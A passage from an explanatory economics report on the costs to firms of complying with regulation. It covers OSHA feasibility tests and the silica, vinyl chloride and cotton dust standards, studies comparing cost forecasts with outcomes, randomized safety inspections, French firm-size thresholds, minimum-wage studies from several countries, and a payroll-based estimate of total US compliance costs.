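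These estimates are larger than those in most studies of pollution and infant health. Mexico did not systematically measure airborne lead outside its capital, so Tanaka and colleagues could not confirm that lead had risen near the plants. But their main estimate for Health Ministry hospitals compares mothers who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year, so differences in medical care are unlikely to explain it.

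The cost of meeting the new limit does not look large enough to cause all this. An engineering estimate that Tanaka and colleagues cite put it at $9.6 million a year for 14 plants, or less than $700,000 each. Spread over the 1.1 million tons of lead that American recyclers produced in 2007, this is about $9 a ton, less than 1% of the price of lead, which averaged well over $1,500 a ton in the years after the rule.

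The burden is larger as a share of what a recycler keeps after paying for used batteries, and it probably varied across plants. An old plant that needed new filters and had to enclose its production areas would pay far more per ton than one that already nearly met the limit. The engineering estimate may also have been too low.

Moving was also unusually easy. Used batteries and refined lead are both cheap enough to ship across the border, and Mexico already had recyclers that could expand. Johnson Controls, a large American maker of car parts, had built a plant there several years before the rule changed. An international treaty on hazardous waste, which the United States has not ratified, left only Canada and Mexico as legal destinations for American batteries. Tanaka and colleagues thought battery recycling might be rare in having both high abatement costs and the ability to move easily,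 so they did not claim that other industries would respond as strongly.

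## Workplace safety standards in the United States

The US Department of Labor's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits workers' exposure to dust, gases and other hazards. When OSHA forecasts the cost of a standard, it compares that cost with an industry's profits as well as its revenue, which the pollution surveys do not do. Researchers have also studied what firms actually spent to comply with several of its older standards.

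### How OSHA decides what an industry can afford

The law that created OSHA in 1970 requires it to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". For such a standard, OSHA has to show that firms have some technical means of complying and that the industry can afford it, but not that the benefits exceed the costs.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit set the test for economic feasibility in a 1980 case about lead, and applied it to silica dust in *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017). A standard is economically feasible if it does not "threaten massive dislocation to, or imperil the existence of, the industry". OSHA must reasonably estimate the cost of compliance and show that this cost is unlikely to destroy the industry or its competitive structure. The estimate need only describe a typical employer, and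 a standard can pass even if it puts some weaker firms out of business. Plants may therefore close under a standard found to be feasible, and later surveys of compliance costs will miss those closures.

To apply the test, OSHA estimates each industry's yearly cost of compliance and divides it by the industry's revenue and by its profit. In its preliminary analysis of the silica rule, OSHA spread the price of equipment over the equipment's life and other one-time costs over ten years, both at a 7% discount rate. It generally considers a standard feasible if the yearly cost is less than 1% of revenue or 10% of profit. OSHA regards these thresholds as fairly low, so it examines a standard that exceeds them more closely but does not automatically reject it.

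The revenue level (1% of revenue) corresponds to firms passing the full cost on to customers, and the profit level (10% of profit) to firms absorbing all of it. The two levels are equal for an industry with a 10% profit margin. In an industry with a 3% margin, a cost of only 0.3% of revenue reaches the profit level.

### The silica rule

Workers breathe in silica when they cut concrete, blast rock or handle sand, and it can cause lung cancer and silicosis, an incurable lung disease. In 2016 OSHA lowered the limit on silica in workplace air to 50 micrograms per cubic meter, from 100 in most industries and 250 in construction. OSHA expected the rule to prevent 642 deaths a year and to cost employers just over $1 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace*.

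Foundries, construction firms and companies that drill for oil and gas by hydraulic fracturing challenged the rule in court. OSHA had estimated these costs for them:

| Industry | Cost, % of revenue | Cost, % of profit | Cost increase needed to reach 10% of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundries, most affected group | Below 1 | 5.62 | 78% |
| Construction, most affected group | Below 1 | 3.66 | 173% |
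| Hydraulic fracturing | 0.56 | 7.94 | 26% |

The last column shows how wrong OSHA could have been before the cost reached the screening level. There was plenty of room for error in construction but little in hydraulic fracturing, where either a 26% rise in cost or a 21% fall in profit would have been enough. Drillers pointed out that oil prices had already fallen sharply. OSHA replied that prices would probably recover, that the rule cost a small fraction of what ordinary swings in energy prices cost the industry, and that drillers had five years to comply.

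Some foundries had never met the old dust limit, so OSHA attributed half of their compliance spending to the old rule and half to the new one. Foundry owners objected that the new rule's share should be larger, because the last reductions in dust are usually the most expensive. OSHA answered that workers above the old limit were exposed to an average of 300 micrograms, and that most of the money would go on the ventilation needed to reduce this to 100. Even if OSHA had attributed all of the spending to the new rule, the cost for the most affected foundries would at most have doubled, to about 11% of profit.

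The two sides also disagreed about whether to estimate costs per exposed worker or per plant. A ventilation system can cost nearly as much for two workers as for ten, so OSHA's per-worker figure could be too low for a plant with few exposed workers. A per-plant figure could be too high if the plant already had some controls or could protect those few workers more cheaply.

The judges upheld OSHA's cost findings in December 2017 because OSHA had substantial evidence for them. They did not decide whose estimates were right, so the ruling does not show that the forecast was accurate.

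Costs were also a heavier burden for small firms than for their industries as a whole. They exceeded the screening levels for small drilling companies and the smallest foundries, but the court held that a rule can be feasible for an industry without being feasible for every firm in it. OSHA uses a stricter level, 5% of profits, to identify harm to small businesses. Small firms' costs exceeded that level in 15 industries, according to *Regulation Review*, published by the American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the rule. About 89% of the more than 650,000 affected employers had fewer than 20 workers.

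The silica standard was still in force in 2026. PolicyRisk's *DOL Seeks Input on Respirable Silica Safety Standards Extension* (2026) reported that the Department of Labor asked in May for comments on extending the standard's monitoring and record-keeping requirements.

### Vinyl chloride

The best-known error in an OSHA forecast concerns vinyl chloride, a cancer-causing gas used to make PVC plastic. In 1974 OSHA cut the workplace exposure limit from 500 parts per million to 1. Manufacturers said they could not meet the new limit and that most of their plants might close. OSHA's own technical consultant also thought the limit infeasible and estimated the total cost at about $1 billion, including new equipment, operating expenses and replacing lost capacity.

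Firms met the limit within 18 months and spent $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter of the forecast, according to *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. They mostly complied in the ways OSHA had expected, by sealing leaks, improving ventilation, modifying their reactors and automating work that had exposed people to the gas. But within a year of the rule, a company had also commercialized a "stripping" process that the forecast had not included, which both improved the production of PVC resin and reduced exposure.

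Production capacity fell only modestly. The Office of Technology Assessment found little sign that the rule had strained the manufacturers' finances or kept them from supplying their customers. Prices rose, so customers bore part of the cost.

### Cotton dust

Textile workers who breathed cotton dust for years often developed a crippling lung disease. In 1978 OSHA cut the dust limit for yarn manufacturing from 1,000 micrograms per cubic meter to 200, with looser limits for weaving and other work. OSHA expected the textile industry to spend $280 million a year in 1982 dollars. The Office of Technology Assessment put the actual figure at $83 million. The share of workers with respiratory disease fell from about 20% to about 1%.

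OSHA had assumed that mills would add enclosures, exhaust fans and filters to their existing machines. Many did, but foreign competition was also pushing mills to modernize. They rebuilt old machines or replaced them with new ones that ran faster, needed fewer workers, made better cloth and gave off less dust. Two feared effects, small firms being unable to borrow enough to comply and business shifting to newer mills, turned out to be modest.

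Some of this spending served as both compliance and ordinary investment. Dividing it between the two requires judgment, so the $83 million is less certain than a figure for filters alone would be. OSHA had also overestimated how many plants and workers the rule would affect, so part of the gap between forecast and outcome was not due to better technology.

### Low spending without full compliance

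The Office of Technology Assessment compared forecasts with outcomes for eight OSHA standards. The table shows the five that limited exposure to a harmful substance. Its dollar figures use various base years between 1974 and 1992.

| Standard and industry | Forecast | Outcome | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974: PVC and its raw material | $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Compliance was easier than expected; new process |
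| Cotton dust, 1978: textiles | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Modernization; too many plants counted |
| Lead, 1978: recycling smelters | $150 million for equipment | At most $20 million | Respirators instead of cleaner air |
| Ethylene oxide, 1984: hospitals | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat more | Many hospitals went beyond the limit |
| Formaldehyde, 1987: foundries | $11.4 million a year | $6.0 million a year | Low-formaldehyde resins instead of ventilation |

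Smelters spent so little on the lead standard, which looks like the greatest success in the table, because they did not do what the rule required. OSHA had told them to reduce airborne lead from 200 micrograms per cubic meter to 50, mainly with better equipment. By 1994 most still exceeded the old limit of 200. They had given workers respirators and protective clothing, and blood lead levels had fallen considerably, but the cost of meeting the new limit remained unknown.

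The price of lead collapsed after 1979, and many small smelters closed because of the combination of low prices and the costs of complying with OSHA and EPA rules. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that far more would have closed if they had spent as much on compliance as OSHA forecast. The low figure therefore partly reflects weak enforcement and survivor bias.

### Forecasts and outcomes for 25 rules

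Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, looked for similar errors in a larger set of rules. They found 25 with both a regulator's forecast and a fairly detailed later estimate of the outcome. Eight were OSHA standards, ten were EPA rules, and the rest came from California and abroad. They called a forecast accurate if the outcome was within its stated range or within 25% of it.

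For each rule, they compared the total cost, the amount of pollution or exposure it removed, and the cost per unit removed. Suppose a regulator expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each. If half of them ignore the rule, the total cost is $10 million instead of $20 million, but each plant that complies still spends $200,000.

| Forecast of | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
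| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Reduction achieved | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

In the paper's detailed results, regulators underestimated the cost per unit of six rules and the total cost of only two. The abstract says that they underestimated the cost of six rules, and people often repeat this as a finding about total cost.

Regulators thus overestimated total costs far more often than they underestimated them. But in four of the 12 cases, firms' compliance differed substantially from what the regulator had expected. One was an OSHA standard for coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking. OSHA's consultant estimated that three steel companies would spend $91 million, but they spent $5 million to $7 million, largely because they did not fully comply.

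The tendency to overestimate disappears for the cost per unit of federal rules. Forecasts were too high for six of the 18 EPA and OSHA rules, accurate for six and too low for six. The other six overestimates were for state and foreign rules. On this evidence, a firm that intends to comply fully with an EPA or OSHA rule has no strong reason to expect a lower cost than the agency predicts.

### Why regulators overestimate

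New technology is the usual explanation for high forecasts of compliance costs. In 1986, for example, no company could commercially produce the chemical that would replace an ozone-destroying one in most new American car air conditioners from 1991. Harrington and colleagues found several such cases, but also described reasons for high forecasts that do not depend on new technology.

One reason compliance can cost less than a regulator estimates is that the regulator has to prove that at least one method of compliance works. It therefore bases its estimate on proven equipment, while firms can use any cheaper method that complies. For the cotton dust standard, OSHA's economists foresaw that mills might modernize, but still based the official estimate mostly on adding equipment to old machines. The Office of Technology Assessment thought OSHA did this because conventional methods were easier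 to defend in court.

Another reason is that low estimates are more likely to be corrected than high ones. If an estimate is too low, companies complain and the regulator raises it, but few people have a reason to complain about one that is too high. Regulators may also weaken a rule shortly before issuing it without lowering the estimate. The public then pays less than forecast but also gets less protection.

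OSHA's estimate of the silica rule's annual cost rose from $658 million in the preliminary analysis to more than $1 billion in the final one. This is consistent with industry comments mostly pushing estimates up, although the increase may also have corrected real omissions.

### How far the sample can be trusted

The 25 rules that Harrington and colleagues studied are a small, nonrandom sample of those that governments have issued. The researchers found them by searching the literature and asking more than 50 experts, so a rule was more likely to be included if its outcome had surprised someone. The Office of Technology Assessment, which supplied much of the evidence on OSHA, had deliberately included controversial standards and described vinyl chloride and cotton dust as classic cases.

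Eight of the 25 rules used prices or tradable permits, which few rules did at the time. Regulators overestimated the cost per unit for seven of the eight. Of the other 17, they overestimated it for five and underestimated it for six, so the apparent tendency to overestimate cost per unit comes entirely from the rules that used prices or permits. One of the eight, the second phase of a program to cut sulfur dioxide from power plants, had not begun when the paper appeared, so the paper used a newer forecast as its outcome.

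These comparisons also leave out indirect costs such as managers' time and discouraged investment. A rule's equipment and operation can cost less than the regulator predicted, but the rule can still cost more than predicted once indirect costs are included.

### Random inspections in California

A standard costs a firm little if nobody enforces it, so researchers also study its cost by looking at what happens to firms after an inspection. Simple comparisons are unreliable because inspectors often visit after an accident. The inspected firms therefore tend to have more injuries than others, and their injury rates usually fall after a bad year even without an inspection.

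California's safety agency avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares 409 of the inspected firms with 409 that the agency could have chosen but did not, matched by industry, region and, where possible, size. It counts injuries from insurance claims because inspectors often make firms keep better injury logs, which can make injuries appear to increase.

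| Outcome | Effect of inspection | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of injuries | −9.4% | Excludes zero |
| Cost of injury claims | −26% | Excludes zero |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had failed, compared with 5.6% of the others. The difference is about five firms and could easily be due to chance.

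The evidence that inspections did no harm is stronger for payroll than for sales. Payroll is unlikely to have fallen by more than 2%, but the range for sales includes a fall of 8%. A compliance cost of 1% of revenue, OSHA's screening level, would be much too small for this study to detect through its effect on sales.

Inspections also saved employers and their insurers money. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that injury claims averaged $25,253 a year per firm, so a 26% reduction saves about $6,600 a year, or roughly 0.3% of payroll. He estimated the total five-year saving at $98,000 to $197,000 by adding $2 to $5 of indirect costs, such as lost production, for every dollar of claims. That $2 to $5 range comes from an insurer's survey of executives, so the five-year totals are much less reliable than the savings on claims.

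The study measures the effect of an inspection, not of the standards themselves, because uninspected firms had to obey the same rules. If both groups had already spent heavily on safety, the comparison would not show it. Levine argued that expensive and useless rules would still have affected the results, since inspectors would have forced firms to spend more without reducing injuries. This is reasonable for the violations inspectors typically find at small firms, which averaged 34 employees, but we can learn little from it about a standard that requires a chemical plant to rebuild its reactors.

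### Productivity in the 1970s

The main evidence that safety rules were expensive comes from Wayne Gray's *The Cost of Regulation* (1987). Gray compared about 450 manufacturing industries and found that productivity growth in the 1970s slowed most in those that OSHA and EPA regulated most heavily. He attributed about 30% of the slowdown in the average industry to the two agencies together, far more than the industries' reported spending would suggest.

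Gray's method can capture costs that forecasts and accounts leave out, such as slower work and disrupted production. But heavily regulated industries such as steel and chemicals also use a lot of energy, and energy prices jumped twice in that decade, so a comparison between industries cannot fully separate the effects of regulation from those of energy prices. When Gray and Shadbegian compared each plant with itself over time, in the work described earlier, the apparent hidden costs of pollution control largely disappeared.

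Timing also matters, because Gray studied the years when both agencies were new and firms were adjusting to many rules at once. The California study began two decades later, when most firms had long since made the largest changes. Grossman and Krueger used injury rates to test whether dangerous industries had lost business to foreign competitors, as they should have if safety rules had raised costs as much as Gray's estimate implies. They found no significant sign of this in trade with Mexico.

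## Labor rules: size thresholds, minimum wages and factory campaigns

A safety standard mostly costs a firm what it spends on equipment and procedures. Minimum wages, mandatory insurance and rules on consulting staff change what the firm pays its workers and how it manages them. The firm recovers some of this cost because workers may accept lower wages in exchange for a benefit, and better-paid workers quit less often. The compliance cost is what remains after these offsets, a figure that doesn't appear in the firm's accounts.

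### Who pays for a mandated benefit

Suppose a law requires employers to provide insurance that costs $1 per hour of work. Workers who value the insurance will accept somewhat lower pay to have it, and employers will offer lower pay because each worker now costs them more. In a competitive labor market, the textbook formula for the part of the dollar that employers bear is:

employer's share = S × (1 − v) / (S + D)

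Here S is the elasticity of labor supply, D is the elasticity of employers' demand for labor, and v is the value workers place on the benefit as a fraction of its cost. If S and D are both 0.5 and workers value each dollar spent on the insurance at 40 cents, employers bear 30 cents of that dollar and wages fall by 70 cents. If workers value it at a full dollar, wages fall by a dollar and the law costs employers nothing.

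Employers seldom cut pay to offset the cost of a mandated benefit. They hold back later raises instead, so they may bear most of the cost for several years. They also cannot cut the pay of workers who already earn the minimum wage, so the benefit costs them most for their lowest-paid workers.

Lower turnover also offsets part of the cost of a higher wage. A restaurant that raises the pay of 20 workers by $1,000 a year each spends $20,000 more a year. If the raise reduces the number who quit each year from 15 to 12, and each replacement costs $2,000 to recruit and train, the restaurant saves $6,000 a year.

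The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026) reports what US employers pay for benefits before any of these adjustments. In June 2026, legally required benefits cost private employers $3.76 an hour for full-time workers, or 7.0% of total compensation, and $2.30 an hour for part-time workers, or 9.1%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) reports that legally required benefits averaged 7.2% of compensation for all private workers in March. Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health programs that mainly serve older people, made up 6.0% of compensation, insurance for injured workers 0.9%, and unemployment insurance 0.4%. The bureau will drop injury insurance from the series starting with the December 2026 data, which will lower the reported total.

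These benefits were 8.7% of total compensation for workers at the 10th percentile of wages and 6.9% for those at the 90th, but 10.6% and 10.2% of wages. Most of the gap in the shares of compensation arises because low-paid workers receive few other benefits, which makes their total compensation smaller relative to their wages.

If labor costs equal 16% of the value of a manufacturer's shipments, as they did in 2005, benefits worth 7.2% of labor cost come to about 1.2% of shipments. That is nearly three times what manufacturers reported spending to operate abatement equipment that year. But firms' compliance cost could be far lower, since workers may have paid for much of the benefits through lower wages. The figure also excludes the cost of other labor rules, such as those requiring overtime premiums and sick leave, which the bureau counts in other categories even when they are required by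 law.

### French rules that begin at 50 employees

Some labor rules apply only to firms above a certain size, so economists can estimate the rules' cost from what firms do to stay below that size. Many French labor laws start to apply at 50 employees. In the 1990s and 2000s, a firm that reached this size had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and prepare a formal plan before laying off many people at once. In French data, unusually many firms have just under 50 employees and unusually few have slightly more.

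A firm that stops at 49 workers to avoid rules that start at 50 gives up the profit that more workers would have brought in. Suppose a firm would employ 56 people if the rules did not exist. The 50th worker would add $3,500 a year to its profit, the 51st $3,000, and so on down to $500 for the 56th, so stopping at 49 costs the firm $14,000 a year. If firms that would otherwise employ 50 to 55 people stay at 49, and firms that would employ more than 56 go past the threshold, this firm must be roughly indifferent between the two, so the rules must cost it about $14,000 a year. At $40,000 per worker, this is 0.6% of the payroll it would have with 56 people. A wider gap in firm sizes above 49 would imply a higher cost.

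The gap alone cannot show whether the cost is a fixed sum or grows with each worker, but the number of larger firms helps distinguish the two. If the rules work like a tax on each worker, every firm above the threshold hires fewer people than it otherwise would, so firms with 100 or 500 workers are also rarer than the pattern among small firms would predict.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, applied this reasoning to French firms from 1995 to 2007. They used a model by the economist Robert Lucas in which more talented managers run larger firms. They found that the rules imposed a cost on firms equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor. The two example firms in the first section have wage bills of 32 and 37 and profits of 8 and 3. If neither could pass the cost on, it would take 9% of the first firm's profit and 28% of the second's.

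This method captures costs that surveys miss, such as managers' time or an owner's dislike of negotiating with a works council. It also counts the cost to firms that stayed at 49 employees to avoid the rules, which an accounting survey would record as zero. However, some firms may keep their official headcount low by using subcontractors or splitting in two. These firms give up less profit than their size suggests, so the method may overstate what the rules cost them.

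The loss to the French economy depends heavily on whether wages can fall. When large firms want fewer workers, flexible wages fall and other firms hire the people no longer needed. If wages are rigid, some of those people stay unemployed and the economy loses what they would have produced. Garicano and colleagues estimated a loss of 1.3% of GDP with fully flexible wages and 3.4% with wages as rigid as they actually were in France. The 2013 version of their paper had a wider range, from below 1% to above 5%, so these totals are much less certain than the direction of the effect.

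A 2.3% tax on labor would come to about 1.5% of GDP even if every French employer paid it, assuming labor receives roughly two thirds of GDP. With rigid wages, the economy therefore loses more than twice as much as firms could have spent on compliance. Workers lose the most, large firms lose less, and small firms gain because they escape the rules and can hire more cheaply.

### Minimum wages and profit margins in Britain

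The United Kingdom introduced a national minimum wage in 1999. *Minimum wages and firm profitability* (Draca, Machin and Van Reenen, 2011) used wages from before the law to identify the firms it would affect most, then compared changes in those firms' profits with changes at other firms. Wages rose and profitability fell significantly at the most affected firms. The results fit a simple model in which each extra pound of wages reduces profit by a pound.

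Profitability fell most in industries where firms had a lot of market power. Such firms have more profit to lose and, as noted earlier, more reason to absorb part of a cost. Draca and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that net entry, the number of firms opening minus the number closing, fell. If it did, the adjustment went beyond lower profits, and customers would eventually have fewer firms to choose from.

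Firms can also respond in ways that don't show up in profits or headcounts. *Minimum wage effects* (Albagli, Costa and Machin, 2024) found no change in total employment after a higher British minimum wage took effect in 2016. Firms moved workers from temporary to permanent jobs and relied less on part-time work, but they also used contracts that guarantee no hours slightly more.

### Customers and owners in Hungary

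Hungary raised its minimum wage much more sharply. In 2000, the government announced that it would increase the monthly minimum from 25,500 forints (about $91) to 40,000 in 2001, and promised 50,000 for 2002. Unions, which had asked for a 13% increase, and employers both opposed the plan because they feared job losses. Within two years, the minimum rose from about 35% of the median wage to 55%.

Harasztosi and Lindner (2019), in *Who Pays for the Minimum Wage?*, used the tax records of 19,485 firms to find out where the money for a minimum wage increase came from. For each firm, they calculated the share of workers who earned less than the new minimum before the increase. They then estimated how much more costs, revenue and profit changed at a firm where this share was 100% than at a similar firm where it was zero.

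A firm's profit is its revenue minus materials, labor, depreciation and some minor items. If labor costs rise, customers must therefore pay more for what the firm adds to its materials, or owners must give up profit. The table shows these changes at fully exposed firms as a percentage of their revenue in 2000.

| Change at fully exposed firms | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Labor cost | +3.8 | +2.1 |
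| Revenue | +6.6 | +3.6 |
| Materials and minor items | +3.8 | +1.9 |
| Profit | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Depreciation | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Paid by customers | 74% of the cost | 77% of the cost |
| Paid by owners | 26% of the cost | 23% of the cost |

After two years, for example, customers paid 6.6 − 3.8 = 2.8 points of the 3.8-point cost, and owners paid the remaining 1.0 point. Some of these customers were firms buying materials or services.

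The same increase was small relative to revenue but large relative to labor costs and profit margins. Total labor cost at fully exposed firms rose by 32.5% in two years, which was equal to 3.8% of revenue because these firms spent most of their revenue on materials. The average profit margin in the sample was 3.2%, so a firm with that margin would have made a loss if it had absorbed the whole increase. Customers paid most of it, so profit fell by about a third of the average margin.

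Employment at fully exposed firms was also about 10% lower after four years, so roughly one in ten low-wage workers lost their job. Firms replaced some of these workers with machines, and the capital stock of fully exposed firms grew by 27%.

Firms could pass so much of the cost on to customers because most of those affected competed with other Hungarian firms that also had to raise wages. But exporters had foreign competitors whose wages had not changed. The table shows the estimated effects, four years later, of a 10% increase in labor cost. Exporters are firms that earned at least 40% of their revenue abroad.

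| Firms | Employment | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All | −2.3% | +0.8% |
| Industries with little foreign trade | About −1% | +1.1% |
| Industries with much foreign trade | −4.9% | −1.7% |
| Exporters | −8.4% | −6.5% |

Harasztosi and Lindner explained this pattern with a model in which each firm raises its price to cover its higher costs. Labor costs are about 18% of exporters' revenue, so a 10% increase in labor costs raises their prices by 1.8%. Harasztosi and Lindner estimated that exporters lose 3.64% of their sales volume for each 1% increase in price, so a 1.8% increase reduces their volume by about 6.6%. The average firm loses only 0.11% of its volume for each 1% increase in price, so the same 1.8% increase reduces its volume by 0.2%.

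Each extra dollar of labor cost, then, led exporters to lose more than $3 in revenue. Foreign competitors presumably took many of those sales, which would make this a relocation effect even if no factory moved. The effect is also larger per dollar than that of abatement costs on US trade with Mexico and Canada, though the first ratio measures lost revenue and the second measures higher net imports.

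### Small firms and restaurants in the United States

American evidence shows how closures can hide part of the cost. *Who's Afraid of the Minimum Wage?* (Rao and Risch, 2024) linked the tax returns of independent businesses from 2010 to 2019 to those of their workers and owners. Within industries with many low earners, it compared firms in states that raised their minimum wage in 2014 with similar firms in states that did not.

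Higher minimum wages raised these firms' wage bills by 7% on average. Surviving firms covered the whole increase with new revenue and earned slightly more profit. Employment changed little, because firms hired fewer people but kept more of their existing workers. The drop in hiring was mostly among teenagers, in part-time jobs that paid less than $4,000 a year.

Some restaurants, by contrast, closed. These were mostly the least productive small ones, and the profit gains went to the more productive small restaurants that survived. When every restaurant's costs rise, prices rise too, but by less than the costs of the least efficient restaurants. Some of those close, and their customers go elsewhere.

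Survivor bias can therefore make a loss for the industry look like a gain. Suppose ten restaurants each earn $50,000 a year. A wage increase closes one, and the other nine then earn $52,000 each. Profit per surviving restaurant rises by 4%, but total profit falls by 6.4%, from $500,000 to $468,000. This bias affects the Hungarian estimates less because they include the effect of closures on revenue and labor cost.

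Rao and Risch also followed the owners who closed their businesses because of a higher minimum wage. Five years later, these people were less likely to own a business than owners who had closed for other reasons, but they earned no less.

### Factory campaigns in Indonesia

American groups filed complaints about workers' rights in Indonesia in 1989 and 1992, and the US government threatened to withdraw the low tariffs it granted to many Indonesian exports. The Indonesian government responded by raising the minimum wage, which doubled in real terms. Activists also campaigned against Nike and other companies over conditions in the factories that made their shoes and clothes.

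Many factories ignored the legal minimum. By 1999 only about half paid their production workers an average wage above it, compared with three quarters in the mid-1980s. Harrison and Scorse (2004), in *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, explain this with a simple model of a firm that weighs the expected penalty against the wages it saves. In simplified form, the firm complies if:

(chance of being caught) × (penalty) > (chance of not being caught) × (wages saved)

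Suppose a factory saves $50,000 a year by paying less than the minimum wage, has a 10% chance of being caught and would face a $200,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $20,000 and the expected saving is $45,000, so the factory breaks the law. If bad publicity could also cost it an order worth $1 million in profit, paying the minimum wage becomes cheaper. A campaign can therefore raise wages without a change in the law.

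Harrison and Scorse compared factories to separate the effects of the minimum wage from those of activist campaigns. The minimum wage applied to all manufacturers, while activists concentrated on textile, clothing and footwear plants, especially those that were foreign-owned or exporting. They estimated that the higher minimum raised the real wages of unskilled workers by 25% between 1990 and 1996. Wages in the targeted plants rose by a further 10% to 20% compared with other foreign-owned or exporting plants. Together, the minimum wage and the campaigns raised real wages at targeted plants by as much as 50%.

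The minimum wage reduced unskilled employment by up to 10 percentage points, but the campaigns did not seem to reduce it. Targeted plants were more likely to close, but the surviving ones hired enough people to make up for the lost jobs. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) again found large wage gains and no significant effect on employment. Profits and investment fell at the targeted firms, and smaller plants were more likely to close.

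Makioka (2021), in *The impact of anti‐sweatshop activism on employment*, found that the campaigns did reduce employment at multinational companies. He argued that this effect did not show up in earlier work because the targeted firms differed from the firms used for comparison. The wage gains and the closures are therefore better established than the claim that the campaigns did not reduce employment.

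Harrison and Scorse followed plants only within Indonesia, so they could not tell whether a closed plant's production had moved to another country. They thought that some plants had probably left, which is plausible because a clothing factory needs little more than sewing machines and a building.

### Labor standards and foreign investment

Harrison and Scorse cite a 1996 study by the economist Keith Maskus, which concluded that weak labor standards were not a significant determinant of foreign investment or trade performance in developing countries. This counts against the idea that companies move to escape labor rules, because countries with weak rules should then attract more foreign investment.

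This evidence is limited because labor standards are at least as hard to measure as environmental ones. Researchers can count how many conventions of the UN's International Labour Organization a country has ratified. But according to work by the economists Nancy Chau and Ravi Kanbur that Harrison and Scorse describe, countries with high domestic standards are the most likely to ratify. Ratifying may add no costs in those countries, in which case investors have no reason to react.

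Written laws are also a poor guide to what investors face, as the Indonesian factories show. Some governments enforce the minimum wage less strictly in export processing zones, the districts where many foreign companies build their factories, though Maskus reported that wages there are generally higher than in the rest of the country. A single national score would miss both the weaker enforcement and the higher wages in these zones.

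The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Foreign companies in developing countries tend to pay more than local ones, so investment can raise a country's labor standards. Countries with strong standards also tend to have better courts, roads and schools, which attract investors. Either link could hide a deterrent effect of strong standards on investors, much as Canada's forests and Mexico's cheap labor obscured the effect of pollution rules on trade.

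Indonesia's exports grew from 15% of manufacturing output in 1990 to 30% in 1996, while its real minimum wage was doubling. The share of output from foreign-owned firms rose from 13% to more than 25% over the decade. Higher wages did not stop foreign companies from coming, but more might have come if wages had stayed low. Comparing exporters with other firms in Hungary gives stronger evidence on relocation, because both groups faced the same law in the same economy.

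### Where labor rules cost more than a few percent

A labor rule's cost as a share of revenue is the percentage it adds to labor cost multiplied by labor's share of revenue. The table shows this cost for a manufacturer that spends 16% of revenue on labor and a service firm, such as a cleaning company, that spends 50%, before either firm passes any of it on to customers or workers.

| Rule | Share of labor cost | Manufacturer, % of revenue | Service firm, % of revenue |
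|---|---|---|---|
| French rules at 50 employees | 2.3% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| US minimum wage increases, exposed industries | 7% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| US legally required benefits | 7.2% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Hungarian minimum wage, fully exposed firms | 32.5% | 5.2% | 16% |

The cost in the Hungarian row is far higher than most pollution and safety costs, and a service firm with an 8% profit margin could not absorb even half of the 16%. The Indonesian increases were similar in size. If unskilled wages were 10% of a clothing factory's revenue, raising them by half would cost it 5% of revenue.

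Minimum wages can cost this much because low-wage employers pay most of their staff close to the minimum, so a large increase affects nearly the whole payroll. Many are restaurants, shops and cleaning companies, which have to be near their customers, so they can raise prices or close but cannot serve those customers from abroad.

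## The payroll cost of complying with all US regulation

Most of the studies described so far measure one rule or one kind of rule, but a firm has to comply with all of them at once. Adding up official estimates would not give the total, because agencies seldom make them. Trebbi and Zhang (2023) note in an early version of *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* that, for 2019, federal agencies put a dollar value on both the costs and the benefits of only five of 55 major rules. In a later version, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated the cost from payrolls instead. They worked out how much of each occupation's time goes to complying with rules and added up the wages firms pay for that time, so the estimate does not rely on managers' guesses about what compliance costs.

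### Scoring occupations

Trebbi and colleagues started with O*NET, a government database that describes each occupation by about 22 tasks, each rated for its importance.

1. They searched all 19,636 tasks for "regulation" and related words, then for 34 other terms such as "statute", "license" and "compliance". After discarding false matches, such as "codes" that meant computer code, they had 829 regulatory tasks.
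2. They gave each of these tasks a score of up to 1. A task that mentioned regulation outright scored 1, and one that matched only the second list scored 0.75. They reduced the score if the task had other aims. One health care task involves keeping up with six subjects, only one of which is regulation, so it counts for a sixth.
3. They averaged the scores of each occupation's tasks, giving more weight to important ones. Compliance officers scored 0.343, lawyers 0.204 and construction managers 0.117.
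4. They applied these scores to the wages at each workplace, using a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey that covers about 1.2 million workplaces every three years.

The result is the share of a firm's wage bill that pays for compliance:

compliance share = sum of (score × workers × wage) / sum of (workers × wage)

Suppose a builder employs people in three occupations, and the laborers have no regulatory tasks:

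| Occupation | Workers | Wage | Score | Compliance wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer | 1 | $70,000 | 0.343 | $24,010 |
| Construction manager | 2 | $90,000 | 0.117 | $21,060 |
| Laborer | 40 | $45,000 | 0 | $0 |

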